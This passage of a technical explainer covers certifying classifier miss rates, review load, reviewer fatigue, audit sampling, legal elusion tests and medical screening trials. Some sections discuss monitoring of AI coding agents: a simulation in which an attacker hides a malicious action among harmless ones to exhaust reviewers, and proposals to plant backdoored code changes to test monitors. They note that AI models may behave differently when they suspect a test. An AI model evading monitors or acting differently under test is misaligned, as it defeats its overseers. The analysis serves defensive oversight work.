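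The rank rule can certify both thresholds, using risky items for the lower one and safe items for the upper one. To have 95% confidence that both limits hold, the operator can certify each threshold with a failure probability of 2.5%. Safe items are easy to find, but there are so many that the limit on wrongful blocks has to be strict. In this queue, a limit of 1% of safe items would allow 9,900 wrongful blocks, almost as many as there are risky items.

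*Dual-Threshold Conformal Deferral for Trustworthy Security Alert Triage* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, applies the two-threshold design to security alerts, with a guarantee that each kind of error averages at most 1%. It reports that the system automated 73.7% of decisions in a simulated operations centre. The system automatically escalated 0.99% of harmless alerts and closed 1.01% of threats, and about half of the alerts it left to analysts were threats. The preprint also reports tests on network traffic from a different dataset. Even after recalibration on labelled examples of that traffic, the worst-affected classifiers deferred 79% to 99% of alerts, which removed most of the reduction in analysts' work.

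### How the load grows as the target tightens

The table below assumes that the scores of risky and safe items follow two bell curves of equal spread. The curves are far enough apart to give the running example's 5% miss rate at a 5% review load. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| True miss rate | Review load | Share of flagged items that are risky | Extra items read per extra risky item caught |
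|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 34% | |
| 5% | 5.0% | 19% | 47 |
| 1% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 258 |
| 0.1% | 39.0% | 2.6% | about 2,600 |

The last column also shows the price a cap implies. At \$2 a review, lowering the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% costs about \$5,300 for each additional risky item caught. If preventing a miss is worth less than that, the 0.1% cap is too strict.

These loads are for true miss rates, and proving a miss rate requires an additional margin. The next table gives the median load for a 5% target certified by the rank rule at 95% confidence. The load varies from sample to sample because the threshold does.

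| Risky items in calibration sample | Random items to label to find them | Misses allowed | Median review load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | about 5,900 | 0 | 14.0% |
| 299 | about 29,900 | 8 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | about 100,000 | 38 | 6.2% |

With 59 labelled risky items, the operator reviews nearly three times the 5.0% of the queue that would be enough if the true miss rates were known. Labelling another 24,000 items to reach 299 risky ones saves about 63,000 reviews on a queue of this size, so it reduces total work on the first queue if a label takes about as much work as a review. Going from 299 to 1,000 risky items takes about 70,000 more labels and saves about 15,000 reviews per queue, so it reduces total work only if the threshold stays in use for about five queues.

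Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) report how much review each of two targets required on real medical images. SCOUT outlines the tissue in digital scans of pathology slides so that later programs analyse the right areas. It also scores each slide for the risk that its outline needs correcting, and flags slides that score above a threshold for review. Tommasino and Rinaldi grouped slides from the same patient where they could identify the patient. They chose the threshold on 128 groups with the fixed-order test from Learn then Test, then applied it to 113 other groups, 21 of which contained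 a failed outline.

| Target | Test slides flagged | Failed groups with any slide flagged | Groups with an unflagged failure | Failure rate among groups with no flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.4% | 61.9% | 11 of 113 | 10.4% |
| 5% | 71.2% | 95.2% | 3 of 113 | 2.9% |

At the 10% target, reviewers read 48 slides, and the number of groups with an unflagged failure fell from 21 to 11, which works out to 4.8 slides for each group removed from the count. Tightening the target to 5% added 61 slides and removed eight more groups, at 7.6 slides each. Reading all 105 slides still unread at the 10% target would have removed the remaining 11 groups at 9.5 slides each, so beyond the 10% target the ranking saved little over reading everything.

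SCOUT's bound limits the missed mass, which is the share of all groups that contain an unflagged failure, but not the miss rate. At the 10% target, 11 of the 21 failed groups had an unflagged failure, a miss rate of 52%. At the 5% target, three of the 21 did, a miss rate of 14%. The 61.9% catch rate at the 10% target looks better because it counts a group as caught if any of its slides was flagged, and in three of those groups a failed slide still got through.

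Tommasino and Rinaldi state that the bound does not cover the failure rate at any one source of slides or the failure rate among unflagged groups, which was 10.4% when the target was 10%. Ten of the 21 failed groups came from one of the eight sources in the test set, so a hospital whose slides resemble that source's could have a failure rate far above the bound.

The size of the calibration sample also limits which targets can be certified. With 128 groups, the test allows up to six groups with unflagged failures for a 10% target and up to two for a 5% target. Even with no such groups, it could not certify a target below 2.3%. At any lower target, SCOUT would send every slide to review, however well its score ranked them.

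### Reviewers who overlook risky items

So far, every risky item that reached a reviewer has counted as caught. If the classifier misses a share $L$ of risky items and reviewers overlook a share $h$ of the risky items they see, the whole process misses

$$L+(1-L)h.$$

With $L=5\%$ and $h=10\%$, the combined miss rate is 14.5%. In the running example, the certificate covers the 500 risky items that never reach a reviewer, but not the 950 that reviewers pass out of the 9,500 they see.

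If reviewers overlook 10% of the positives they read, the whole process will miss at least 10% at any threshold, even if they read the entire queue. Cutting the classifier's miss rate from 5% to 1% triples the review load in the table above, but lowers the miss rate of the whole process only from 14.5% to 10.9%.

Even that gain assumes that reviewers stay equally alert when a larger share of the queue is safe. In the same table, the risky share of flagged items falls from 19% to 6.5%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also answered faster when no target was present and were less inclined to report one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained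 searchers when 10% or fewer of the images contain a target, and miss rates of up to 30% among radiologists.

If the lower threshold raised the share that reviewers overlook from 10% to 13.6%, it would cancel the classifier's improvement. These experiments involved searching images, so the effect may differ in size for other kinds of review. But an operator can't assume that $h$ stays constant when the threshold changes.

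Reviewers may also be unaware of what they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how reviewer fatigue might affect a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. He labelled 125 actions by hand, many of them chosen to be difficult, and used fixed rules and a language model to score their risk. He set a penalty of 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked and 1 for escalating a safe one. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

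He then assumed a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, but never falls below 20%. Under this assumption, escalating every action let more of the dangerous ones through than escalating about two thirds of all actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
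|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan presents this as a result of the model, not a finding about people. He assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from reviewers. The labels are one person's judgement, and three simulated reviewers (a language model playing different roles) agreed with one another only moderately. Two thirds of the actions count as dangerous, so the percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary stream of actions.

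The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer read the riskiest actions first, adding low-scoring ones at the end could not tire them before the important decisions. Escalating everything would then be the best policy under the same fatigue curve, because a tired reviewer who catches 20% of dangerous actions still does better than a guard that allows them all. A bank can sort its fraud queue this way each morning, but a coding agent that needs approval before its next step can't wait for the rest of the day's actions to arrive and be sorted.

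An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% resisted the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### Queues beyond capacity

Some flagged items may never reach a reviewer. Suppose reviewers in the running example can read only 40,000 of the 50,000 flagged items before the next queue arrives. If they choose items at random, they leave a fifth of the flagged risky items unread. The miss rate is then 24% before counting reviewer errors, and 31.6% if reviewers also overlook 10% of the risky items they read.

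Reading the highest-scoring items first limits the rise in the miss rate. With the bell-shaped scores above, the 10,000 lowest-scoring flagged items contain only about 145 risky ones, so leaving them unread raises the miss rate to 6.4%, or to 15.8% with reviewer errors. But it also raises the effective threshold, so the operator's certificate no longer applies.

Delay can do harm even when reviewers eventually read everything, because a fraudulent payment may settle before anyone looks at it. Waiting times rise steeply as the workload approaches the reviewers' capacity. In the standard model of one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review is five times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and twenty times at 95%.

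The algorithm in Lykouris (2024), *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, accounts for this delay when it chooses which posts to send to reviewers. It weighs the harm from posts that nobody reviews against the harm from delay, which depends on how many posts it has already sent. Reviews also supply the labels from which it learns, so congestion slows its learning too. *QUEST* (2021), which describes Facebook's simulator for its moderation queues, treats posts as incoming calls and reviewers as call-centre agents. Facebook faced a similar conflict in staffing because it had to divide reviewers' time between enforcing its policies and labelling data to train classifiers.

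Reviewers at AI companies read only a tiny share of what automated monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures, in which monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week and people review about 50. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first. Because only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, the miss rate of the whole process depends heavily on that filtering, which a certificate for the monitor's threshold does not cover. The paper also considers an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. Reading them all at 50 a week would take nearly two years, although a company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

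### Measuring reviewers with planted cases

An operator can estimate how much reviewers overlook by putting known risky items into their queue. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats on average. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

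The binomial bound also applies to reviewers' misses on planted cases. If reviewers overlook 30 of 300, the upper bound on their miss rate is 14.0% at 97.5% confidence. If a certificate also establishes, at 97.5% confidence, that the classifier misses at most 5% of risky items, then the whole process misses at most 18.3% with 95% confidence. The calculation requires the planted cases to be as hard to recognise as the real risky items that the classifier flags, because easier cases would make the bound too low.

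The threat images planted to test airport screeners often look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images and, after correcting for the sample's excess of missed threats, estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener who recognises such an image as a test may detect it without being any better at finding real weapons.

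Planting cases also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because it makes targets more common. Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment with seven possible remedies for missed rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. The detection rate measured during such a burst may not last once targets become rare again.

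*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several other checks, including comparing the time a review takes with the time available. It also recommends reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. If a machine has a known error rate and its reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is not an independent check.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout AI agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The resulting figure would cover the classifier's misses, the unread flags and the reviewers' errors together. Clinical laboratories, they note, have to take similar tests, in which they process samples with known but undisclosed results. They say that no AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. They also expect these tests to overstate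 detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted flaws are also not a random sample of real ones, so even a large test provides little evidence about kinds of flaw that its designers did not think of.

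## Why the auditor must sample the unflagged items

In ordinary operation, only flagged items get labels. In the running example, each new queue gives the operator another 50,000 labels, but none of them comes from the 950,000 unflagged items, where the misses are.

### Two queues that look the same

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that an auditor can't usefully bound the missed mass with labels only from flagged items, however many there are. Suppose a procedure takes every item's score and the flagged items' labels, and reports an upper bound on the missed mass. The procedure is valid at 95% confidence if its bound holds in at least 95% of runs, whatever the true labels are.

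Suppose two queues have the same million items, the same scores, and the same labels on the flagged items. Of the 950,000 unflagged items, 500 are risky in the first queue and all are risky in the second. The procedure receives the same information from both queues, so it gives the same answers. The missed mass in the second queue is 95%, so a valid procedure has to report a bound of at least 95% in at least 95% of runs. It therefore has to do the same for the first queue, where the missed mass is 0.05%. The auditor could have reached a bound of 95% without any labels, since the missed mass can never exceed the unflagged share of the queue.

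The proof covers only procedures that are valid for every possible labelling, including one where all 950,000 unflagged items are risky, which an operator might call unrealistic. An auditor who assumes something about the unflagged items can conclude more. A natural assumption is that risk never rises as the score falls, so unflagged items are no riskier than the flagged items just above the threshold. With the bell-shaped scores used earlier, about 145 of the 10,000 lowest-scoring flagged items are risky, or 1.45%. At that rate, the 950,000 unflagged items could include up to 13,775 misses, which is more than the 10,000 risky items in the whole queue. The assumption also fails for items the model can't read properly, such as text hidden in images, which an auditor would particularly want to find.

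### How many labels an audit needs

The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged pool. Suppose the operator flags 10,000 of a million items, and the auditor wants to rule out 1,000 or more misses among the other 990,000. In the simplest audit, the auditor labels $n$ random unflagged items and passes the classifier only if none is risky. If the pool of $N_0$ items contains $m$ risky ones, the chance of drawing none of them is at most $(1-n/N_0)^m$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

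$$n=N_0\left(1-\delta^{1/m}\right)\approx\frac{N_0}{m}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

At 95% confidence the auditor needs about 2,960 labels. (The binomial bound, which ignores that the pool is finite, asks for 2,965.)

A cleverer audit can't do much better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider any audit that wrongly passes a pool with $m$ or more misses at most a fraction $\delta$ of the time, and fails a pool with no misses at most a fraction $\beta$ of the time. On a pool with no misses, the average number $T$ of unflagged items it labels must satisfy

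$$\mathbb{E}[T]\ge(1-\beta-\delta)\frac{N_0}{m}.$$

The proof compares an audit of a clean pool with an audit of the same pool after someone has secretly made $m$ random items risky. The chance that the audit labels any of those items is at most $mT/N_0$. If it labels none of them, it gets the same results as in the clean pool and passes the classifier. An audit that labels too few items would therefore pass the bad pool too often.

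The bound holds even if the auditor chooses each item after seeing the previous labels, because as long as every label is "safe", the labels give the auditor no reason to change the next choice. Labelling every flagged item doesn't help either.

| Misses to rule out among 990,000 items | Labels needed, with none risky | Average labels that any audit needs | Recall shown if 10,000 items are risky | Recall shown if 1,100 items are risky |
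|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 2,960 | 891 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 or more | about 29,200 | 8,910 | 99% | 91% |
| 10 or more | about 256,000 | 89,100 | 99.9% | 99% |
| Any at all | 940,500 | 891,000 | 100% | 100% |

The table sets both $\beta$ and $\delta$ to 5%. In the first row, the simple audit uses about 3.3 times as many labels as the theoretical minimum, but most of that gap comes from a rough step in the proof. For an audit that always passes a clean pool, an exact calculation of the chance of overlooking the planted items gives 2,960 labels, the same as the simple audit.

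### The second sample

In the first row of the table, about 3,000 clean labels show that the classifier missed fewer than 1,000 risky items. If the queue contains 10,000 risky items, the classifier's recall is at least 90%. If it contains only 1,100, the classifier may have caught as few as 101, a recall of 9%. The labels from the unflagged pool are the same in both cases, so to estimate recall the auditor also has to know how many risky items the classifier caught.

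If reviewers accurately read every flagged item, the operator already knows the number of risky items flagged, $M_1$. Otherwise the auditor can estimate it by drawing a second random sample from the flagged items. If $M_0$ is the number of risky items missed, recall is $M_1/(M_1+M_0)$. A lower bound on $M_1$ and an upper bound on $M_0$ give a lower bound on recall, which fails with probability at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities.

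Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari apply this to their corpus of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 300 unflagged sentences contained no relevant ones, which showed that the filter missed at most 853. They also sample 500 of the 30,000 flagged sentences and suppose that 100 are relevant. The hypergeometric calculation shows that the filter caught at least 4,983 relevant sentences, so its recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85.4%, with 95% confidence overall. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower this bound to 79.5%, and two would lower it to 74.9%.

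Here too, a test that allows no misses can fail a good classifier. In the running example, the classifier catches 9,500 risky items and misses 500. To show a recall of 90%, the auditor has to rule out 1,056 misses, which takes a sample of about 2,690 unflagged items with no risky ones among them. The classifier has only a 24% chance of passing that test. If the auditor instead labels about 15,300 unflagged items and allows up to ten risky ones, the chance of passing rises to about 81%.

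### Sampling the likeliest misses more often

Misses tend to score higher than other unflagged items, so sampling all unflagged items equally seems wasteful. For example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has missed them, had received the AI model's highest score of 10 at screening.

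An auditor can split the unflagged pool into score bands (strata), sample some bands more heavily, and weight the results to compensate. If band $s$ has $N_s$ items and the auditor finds $k_s$ risky ones among $n_s$ labelled, the estimated number of misses is

$$\hat M_0=\sum_s \frac{N_s}{n_s}\,k_s.$$

For an upper bound, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari replace each observed rate $k_s/n_s$ with its own upper bound and divide $\delta$ among the bands.

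Suppose a classifier misses 500 items, with 450 of them among the 10,000 unflagged items closest to the threshold and 50 among the other 980,000. If the auditor labels a uniform sample of 3,000 unflagged items, the estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 410, almost as large as the true count of 500. Labeling 1,000 of the 10,000 items closest to the threshold and 2,000 of the others reduces the standard deviation to about 170.

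However, oversampling loosens the guarantee at this sample size. With typical results, the upper bound is about 1,560 misses from the uniform sample and about 2,400 from the two-band sample. About 1,800 of those 2,400 come from the lower band, where the auditor labeled only 2,000 of 980,000 items and found no misses. The lower-bound theorem explains this. The auditor can't assume that misses lie near the threshold, so only labels far below it can rule out misses there.

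Oversampling the upper band can lower the bound if the auditor can label enough items in both bands. With 30,000 labels, reading the whole upper band and 20,000 items from the lower one would typically give a bound of about 680, compared with 760 for a uniform sample.

### Elusion tests and a court's protocol

Lawyers have sampled unflagged documents for well over a decade. In an elusion test, the party handing over documents reviews a random sample of those it rejected. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over neck-worn cooling fans in which a court-appointed special master worked with the parties on an order requiring such a test. The rejected set included documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant, so the test covered relevant documents that the reviewers had misjudged as well as those the search terms had missed.

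*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. In the running example, two percent of the 950,000 unflagged documents is 19,000, nearly twice the number of risky items. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), quoting a sample's margin of error misleads lawyers into thinking the sample gives recall to the same precision. The sample is still more useful than its margin suggests. If none of the 2,399 sampled documents were risky, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that there were at most about 1,190 misses.

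A 2018 order by the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out a more complete design. It applies once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant ("responsive") documents. A party that has used a classifier then proceeds as follows.

1. It divides the collection into documents that the review identified as responsive, documents that human reviewers rejected, and documents that the classifier excluded from human review.
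2. It draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these three groups.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together, and a lawyer who knows the case labels them without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had labelled it before.
4. It gives the opposing party and the special master the labels, an estimate of recall, and copies of the responsive documents it had missed, apart from privileged ones.

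Mixing the documents keeps the lawyer from assuming that one is irrelevant because someone has already rejected it. It also makes responsive documents common in the sample, which should help because there is evidence that people overlook rare targets. ACEDS also recommends sampling all three groups.

The table applies the court's formula to the running example, assuming that reviewers overlook 10% of the risky items they read and never mistake a safe item for a risky one. The sample counts are close to their expected values.

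| Group | Items | Sampled | Risky in sample | Estimated risky in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked risky | 8,550 | 500 | 500 | 8,550 |
| Reviewers marked safe | 41,450 | 500 | 11 | 912 |
| Nobody read | 950,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 475 |

The estimated recall is 86%, close to the true 85.5%. But each risky item in the last sample stands for 475 others, so finding none would raise the estimate to 90% and finding two would lower it to 82%. A certificate with 95% confidence could guarantee a recall of only about 65% if the failure probability were split equally among the three samples.

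The court described an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but not decisive, and it did not ask for a certificate. It told the parties to consider how important the missed documents are and whether they duplicate others. The opposing party has copies of those documents, so it can judge this for itself. If the parties disagree about whether the review is complete, the special master decides.

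The protocol also leaves a gap because it covers only documents that survive keyword searches and other initial filters. It assumes that someone has already established that this collection is adequate. A relevant document that matches no keyword would appear in none of the three samples. The elusion test in the cooling-fan case included such documents.

Opposing parties can't always obtain these samples. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, LinkedIn applied 25 search strings and then used a generative AI tool to decide which of the remaining documents were responsive. DLA Piper (2026) reports that people checked samples from each category the tool assigned. The plaintiffs asked the court to make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files and disclose elusion estimates. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the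 judge refused both.

According to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), the court treated the request for metrics as "discovery on discovery", which requires evidence of a specific deficiency. A party that sees only the documents it receives would struggle to supply that evidence, because it can't tell from them how many others the search missed. It would need another source, such as an email it already has that LinkedIn should have produced.

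### Deciding when to stop reading

Medical researchers face a similar problem in systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a question. A database search may return 20,000 abstracts. A classifier ranks them, reviewers read from the top, and the classifier updates the ranking as they go. The reviewers have to decide when they can stop.

Some stopping rules end a review without sampling the unread documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes one that stops after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the workload predictable but ignores how many relevant documents there are. Another, borrowed from legal review, stops after $2{,}399+1.2R$ documents, where $R$ is the number of relevant documents found so far. Neither rule can support a certificate, because each would stop at the same point even if every unread document were relevant.

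Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite a rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen that uses a hypergeometric test to certify a recall target. Suppose reviewers have read 5,000 of the 20,000 abstracts and found 190 eligible studies. If their recall is below 95%, at least 11 eligible studies remain among the 15,000 unread abstracts. The reviewers can rule that out at 95% confidence by reading about 3,600 more abstracts in random order instead of ranked order, provided none is eligible. If they had found 1,900 eligible studies, recall below 95% would mean at least 101 remained, and ruling that out would take only about 440 abstracts. The test therefore requires the most reading on narrow questions with few eligible studies. Reviewers who test again after a failure need to allow for the extra chance of passing.

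*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tries to estimate the number of unfound documents with less reading. Ecologists use Chao's estimator to estimate the number of unseen species from the number seen only once or twice. The "optimistic" version of the stopping rule uses the estimate itself, and the "conservative" version uses the 95% confidence interval. In simulations, the conservative version with the original estimator reached recall similar to earlier methods while requiring less reading. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how unfound documents relate to found ones. An eligible study that uses unfamiliar terminology, and that the classifier would therefore never rank highly, could violate that assumption without changing any label the reviewers have seen.

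### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the labels of unflagged items eventually become known. Customers report fraudulent payments that a bank let through, and cancers that screening missed may later cause symptoms. These outcomes can cover the whole unflagged pool without anyone paying for labels, but they arrive late.

The Swedish MASAI trial used later outcomes to test AI in breast screening. In one group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group 52,872. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women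 with AI and 5.0 without it.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues looked for what screening had missed by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (missed mass) | 1.55 | 1.76 |
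| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, but it did not show that AI reduced the rate.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. The rates imply about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers that radiologists found with AI may also have been too slow-growing to cause symptoms within two years. Finding such a cancer counts as a success, but nobody records a miss if screening overlooks it. Sensitivity measured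 this way can therefore rise when a system finds more slow-growing cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

An auditor who relies on outcomes can also count misses that no reader could have avoided. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (69%), the radiologists saw no abnormality even in retrospect. An auditor using interval cancers as labels therefore has to decide whether "risky" means that a cancer was visible at screening or that one appeared within two years. Under the first definition, most of these cases would not be misses.

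### When the labels are wrong

Labellers who overlook risky items make the bound on misses too low, which the sensitivity correction described earlier can fix if someone knows how often it happens. Labellers who mark safe items as risky raise the bound, and can raise it a lot because nearly every unflagged item is safe. Suppose the auditor samples 2,960 items from a pool of 990,000, the sample contains no misses, and the labeller wrongly marks one safe item in a thousand as risky. The sample would then contain about three false alarms, which raise the bound from 1,000 misses to about 2,600. The higher bound is still valid, and a second expert can remove the false alarms by checking three items. Finding risky items that the labeller overlooked would require rereading the other 2,957.

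Auditors can also use a language model as a judge, which makes labels cheap but less reliable. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine many judge labels with a small random sample that people have also labelled. They want to show that a language model's failure rate is below a target $\alpha$. In the human-labelled sample, they measure the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it marks as failures, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it marks as failures. If the true failure rate equals the target, the judge will on average mark a share

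$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

of the answers as failures. The test passes the model only if the judge's observed rate is far enough below this value to allow for sampling error. With $n_J$ judge labels, and human labels for $n_r$ failures and $n_s$ good answers, the cut-off at 95% confidence is

$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\alpha^2\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_r}+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_s}}.$$

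Suppose the target is 25%, and there are 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures. If the judge's measured rates are 90% and 10%, then $\alpha'$ is 30% and the cut-off is 25%. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be about 29%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating those rates the "oracle gap". They acknowledge that prediction-powered inference, another way of combining human and judge labels, often has more power, but they prefer a method that shows how good the judge is.

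Feng and colleagues describe their error control as valid in finite samples, but the cut-off uses a bell-curve approximation that can fail when counts are small. If the judge makes no false positives on 75 good answers, the last term under the square root is zero, which treats the judge's false positive rate as if it were known to be zero. Yet that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3.9%.

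The method also works poorly when misses are rare. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 1% of unflagged items are risky, using 100,000 judge labels and 1,000 human-labelled safe items. If the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, $\alpha'$ is 5.85% and the cut-off is about 4.7%. Even in a pool with no risky items, the judge would mark about 5% as risky, which is above the cut-off, so a perfect classifier would usually fail. If the 1,000 human-labelled items were a random sample of the unflagged pool, they alone would show that at most 0.3% of the pool is risky.

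Measuring the true positive rate is harder still, because a small random sample of the unflagged pool contains few risky items, if any. Risky items from the flagged pool are a poor substitute, because the classifier caught them, and a judge built on a similar model may also detect them more easily than the ones the classifier missed. Suppose the judge in the 25% example catches 90% of flagged risky items but only 40% of unflagged ones. It would mark 17.5% of items as risky in an unflagged pool where 25% are, and the pool would pass a test with a cut-off of 25%. To measure the judge's error rate on unflagged items, the auditor needs human labels for risky items from the unflagged pool.

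## When the deployed population differs from the sample

A certificate applies to later items only if they are exchangeable with the sampled ones. If the stream changes, the calculation behind the certificate is still correct, but it no longer describes the items the classifier is scoring. How much this matters depends on what changed and on which error rate the operator certified.

### When risky items become more or less common

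The miss rate depends only on how risky items score. If risky items become three times as common but otherwise look the same, the classifier misses the same share of them, but the missed mass and the false omission rate both rise because there are more risky items to miss. The table applies this to the running example of a million items.

| Queue | Miss rate | Missed mass | False omission rate | Review load |
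|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% risky | 5% | 0.05% | 0.053% | 5.0% |
| 3% risky, same kinds of risky item | 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 6.8% |
| 3% risky, with the extra items from one new campaign that the classifier half misses | 35% | 1.05% | 1.1% | 5.9% |

The last row is often more realistic, because risky items tend to become more common when something new arrives. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests monitors for safety classifiers on simulated streams of this kind, in which a single campaign is added to ordinary traffic and its rate rises steadily to 30%.

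A fall in prevalence also weakens the bound on the miss rate that an operator derives from a bound on the missed mass. If the missed mass is at most 0.05%, the miss rate is at most 5% when 1% of items are risky, but the bound rises to 10% when 0.5% are.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show how a correction for prevalence can itself cause misses. They tested models that predict two-year mortality in lung-cancer patients on 123 patients from a different group, where deaths were less common than in the training data. Of these patients, 28 (22.8%) died. The system either releases a patient without review or sends the case to a doctor, so a miss is a released patient who later died.

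Li and colleagues shifted every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so that the average predicted risk matched the new death rate. They then used all the calibration patients to set a single threshold, aiming for the system's set of possible outcomes to include the right one for 90% of patients. For a model based on clinical data, the shift cut the review load from 100% to 42.5%, but the system then released 39% of the patients who died. Across all patients, the share of sets that included the right outcome fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%.

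The 90% target permits this result because it allows errors on 10% of all patients. If those errors all fall on the 22.8% who die, the system can be wrong about 44% of that group.

Setting the threshold on the deaths alone prevents this, but the average rule needs at least nine deaths for a 10% target. With eight, $1/(n+1)$ is 11.1%, so no finite threshold meets the target even if the model misses none of them, and the system releases nobody. Li and colleagues calibrated on 31 patients in each random split. These included about seven deaths on average, and about 77% of the splits had fewer than nine. Calibrating on deaths alone reduced the share of dying patients who were released to 1.7% by sending 95.6% of all patients to review. With 61 calibration patients, 85% still went to review. Every split reuses the same 123 patients, so the exact percentages may not carry over to another hospital.

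### Moving to a new site

Risky items can score differently in deployment even if they are as common as they were in the sample. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, measured this with a model that outlines organs in CT scans. For each of 12 organs, they certified a threshold on AMOS, the research collection that supplied the training scans. The target was to miss at most 10% of the organ's voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), averaged over patients, with 90% confidence. In repeated tests on other AMOS scans, each organ's threshold met the target at least 95% of the time.

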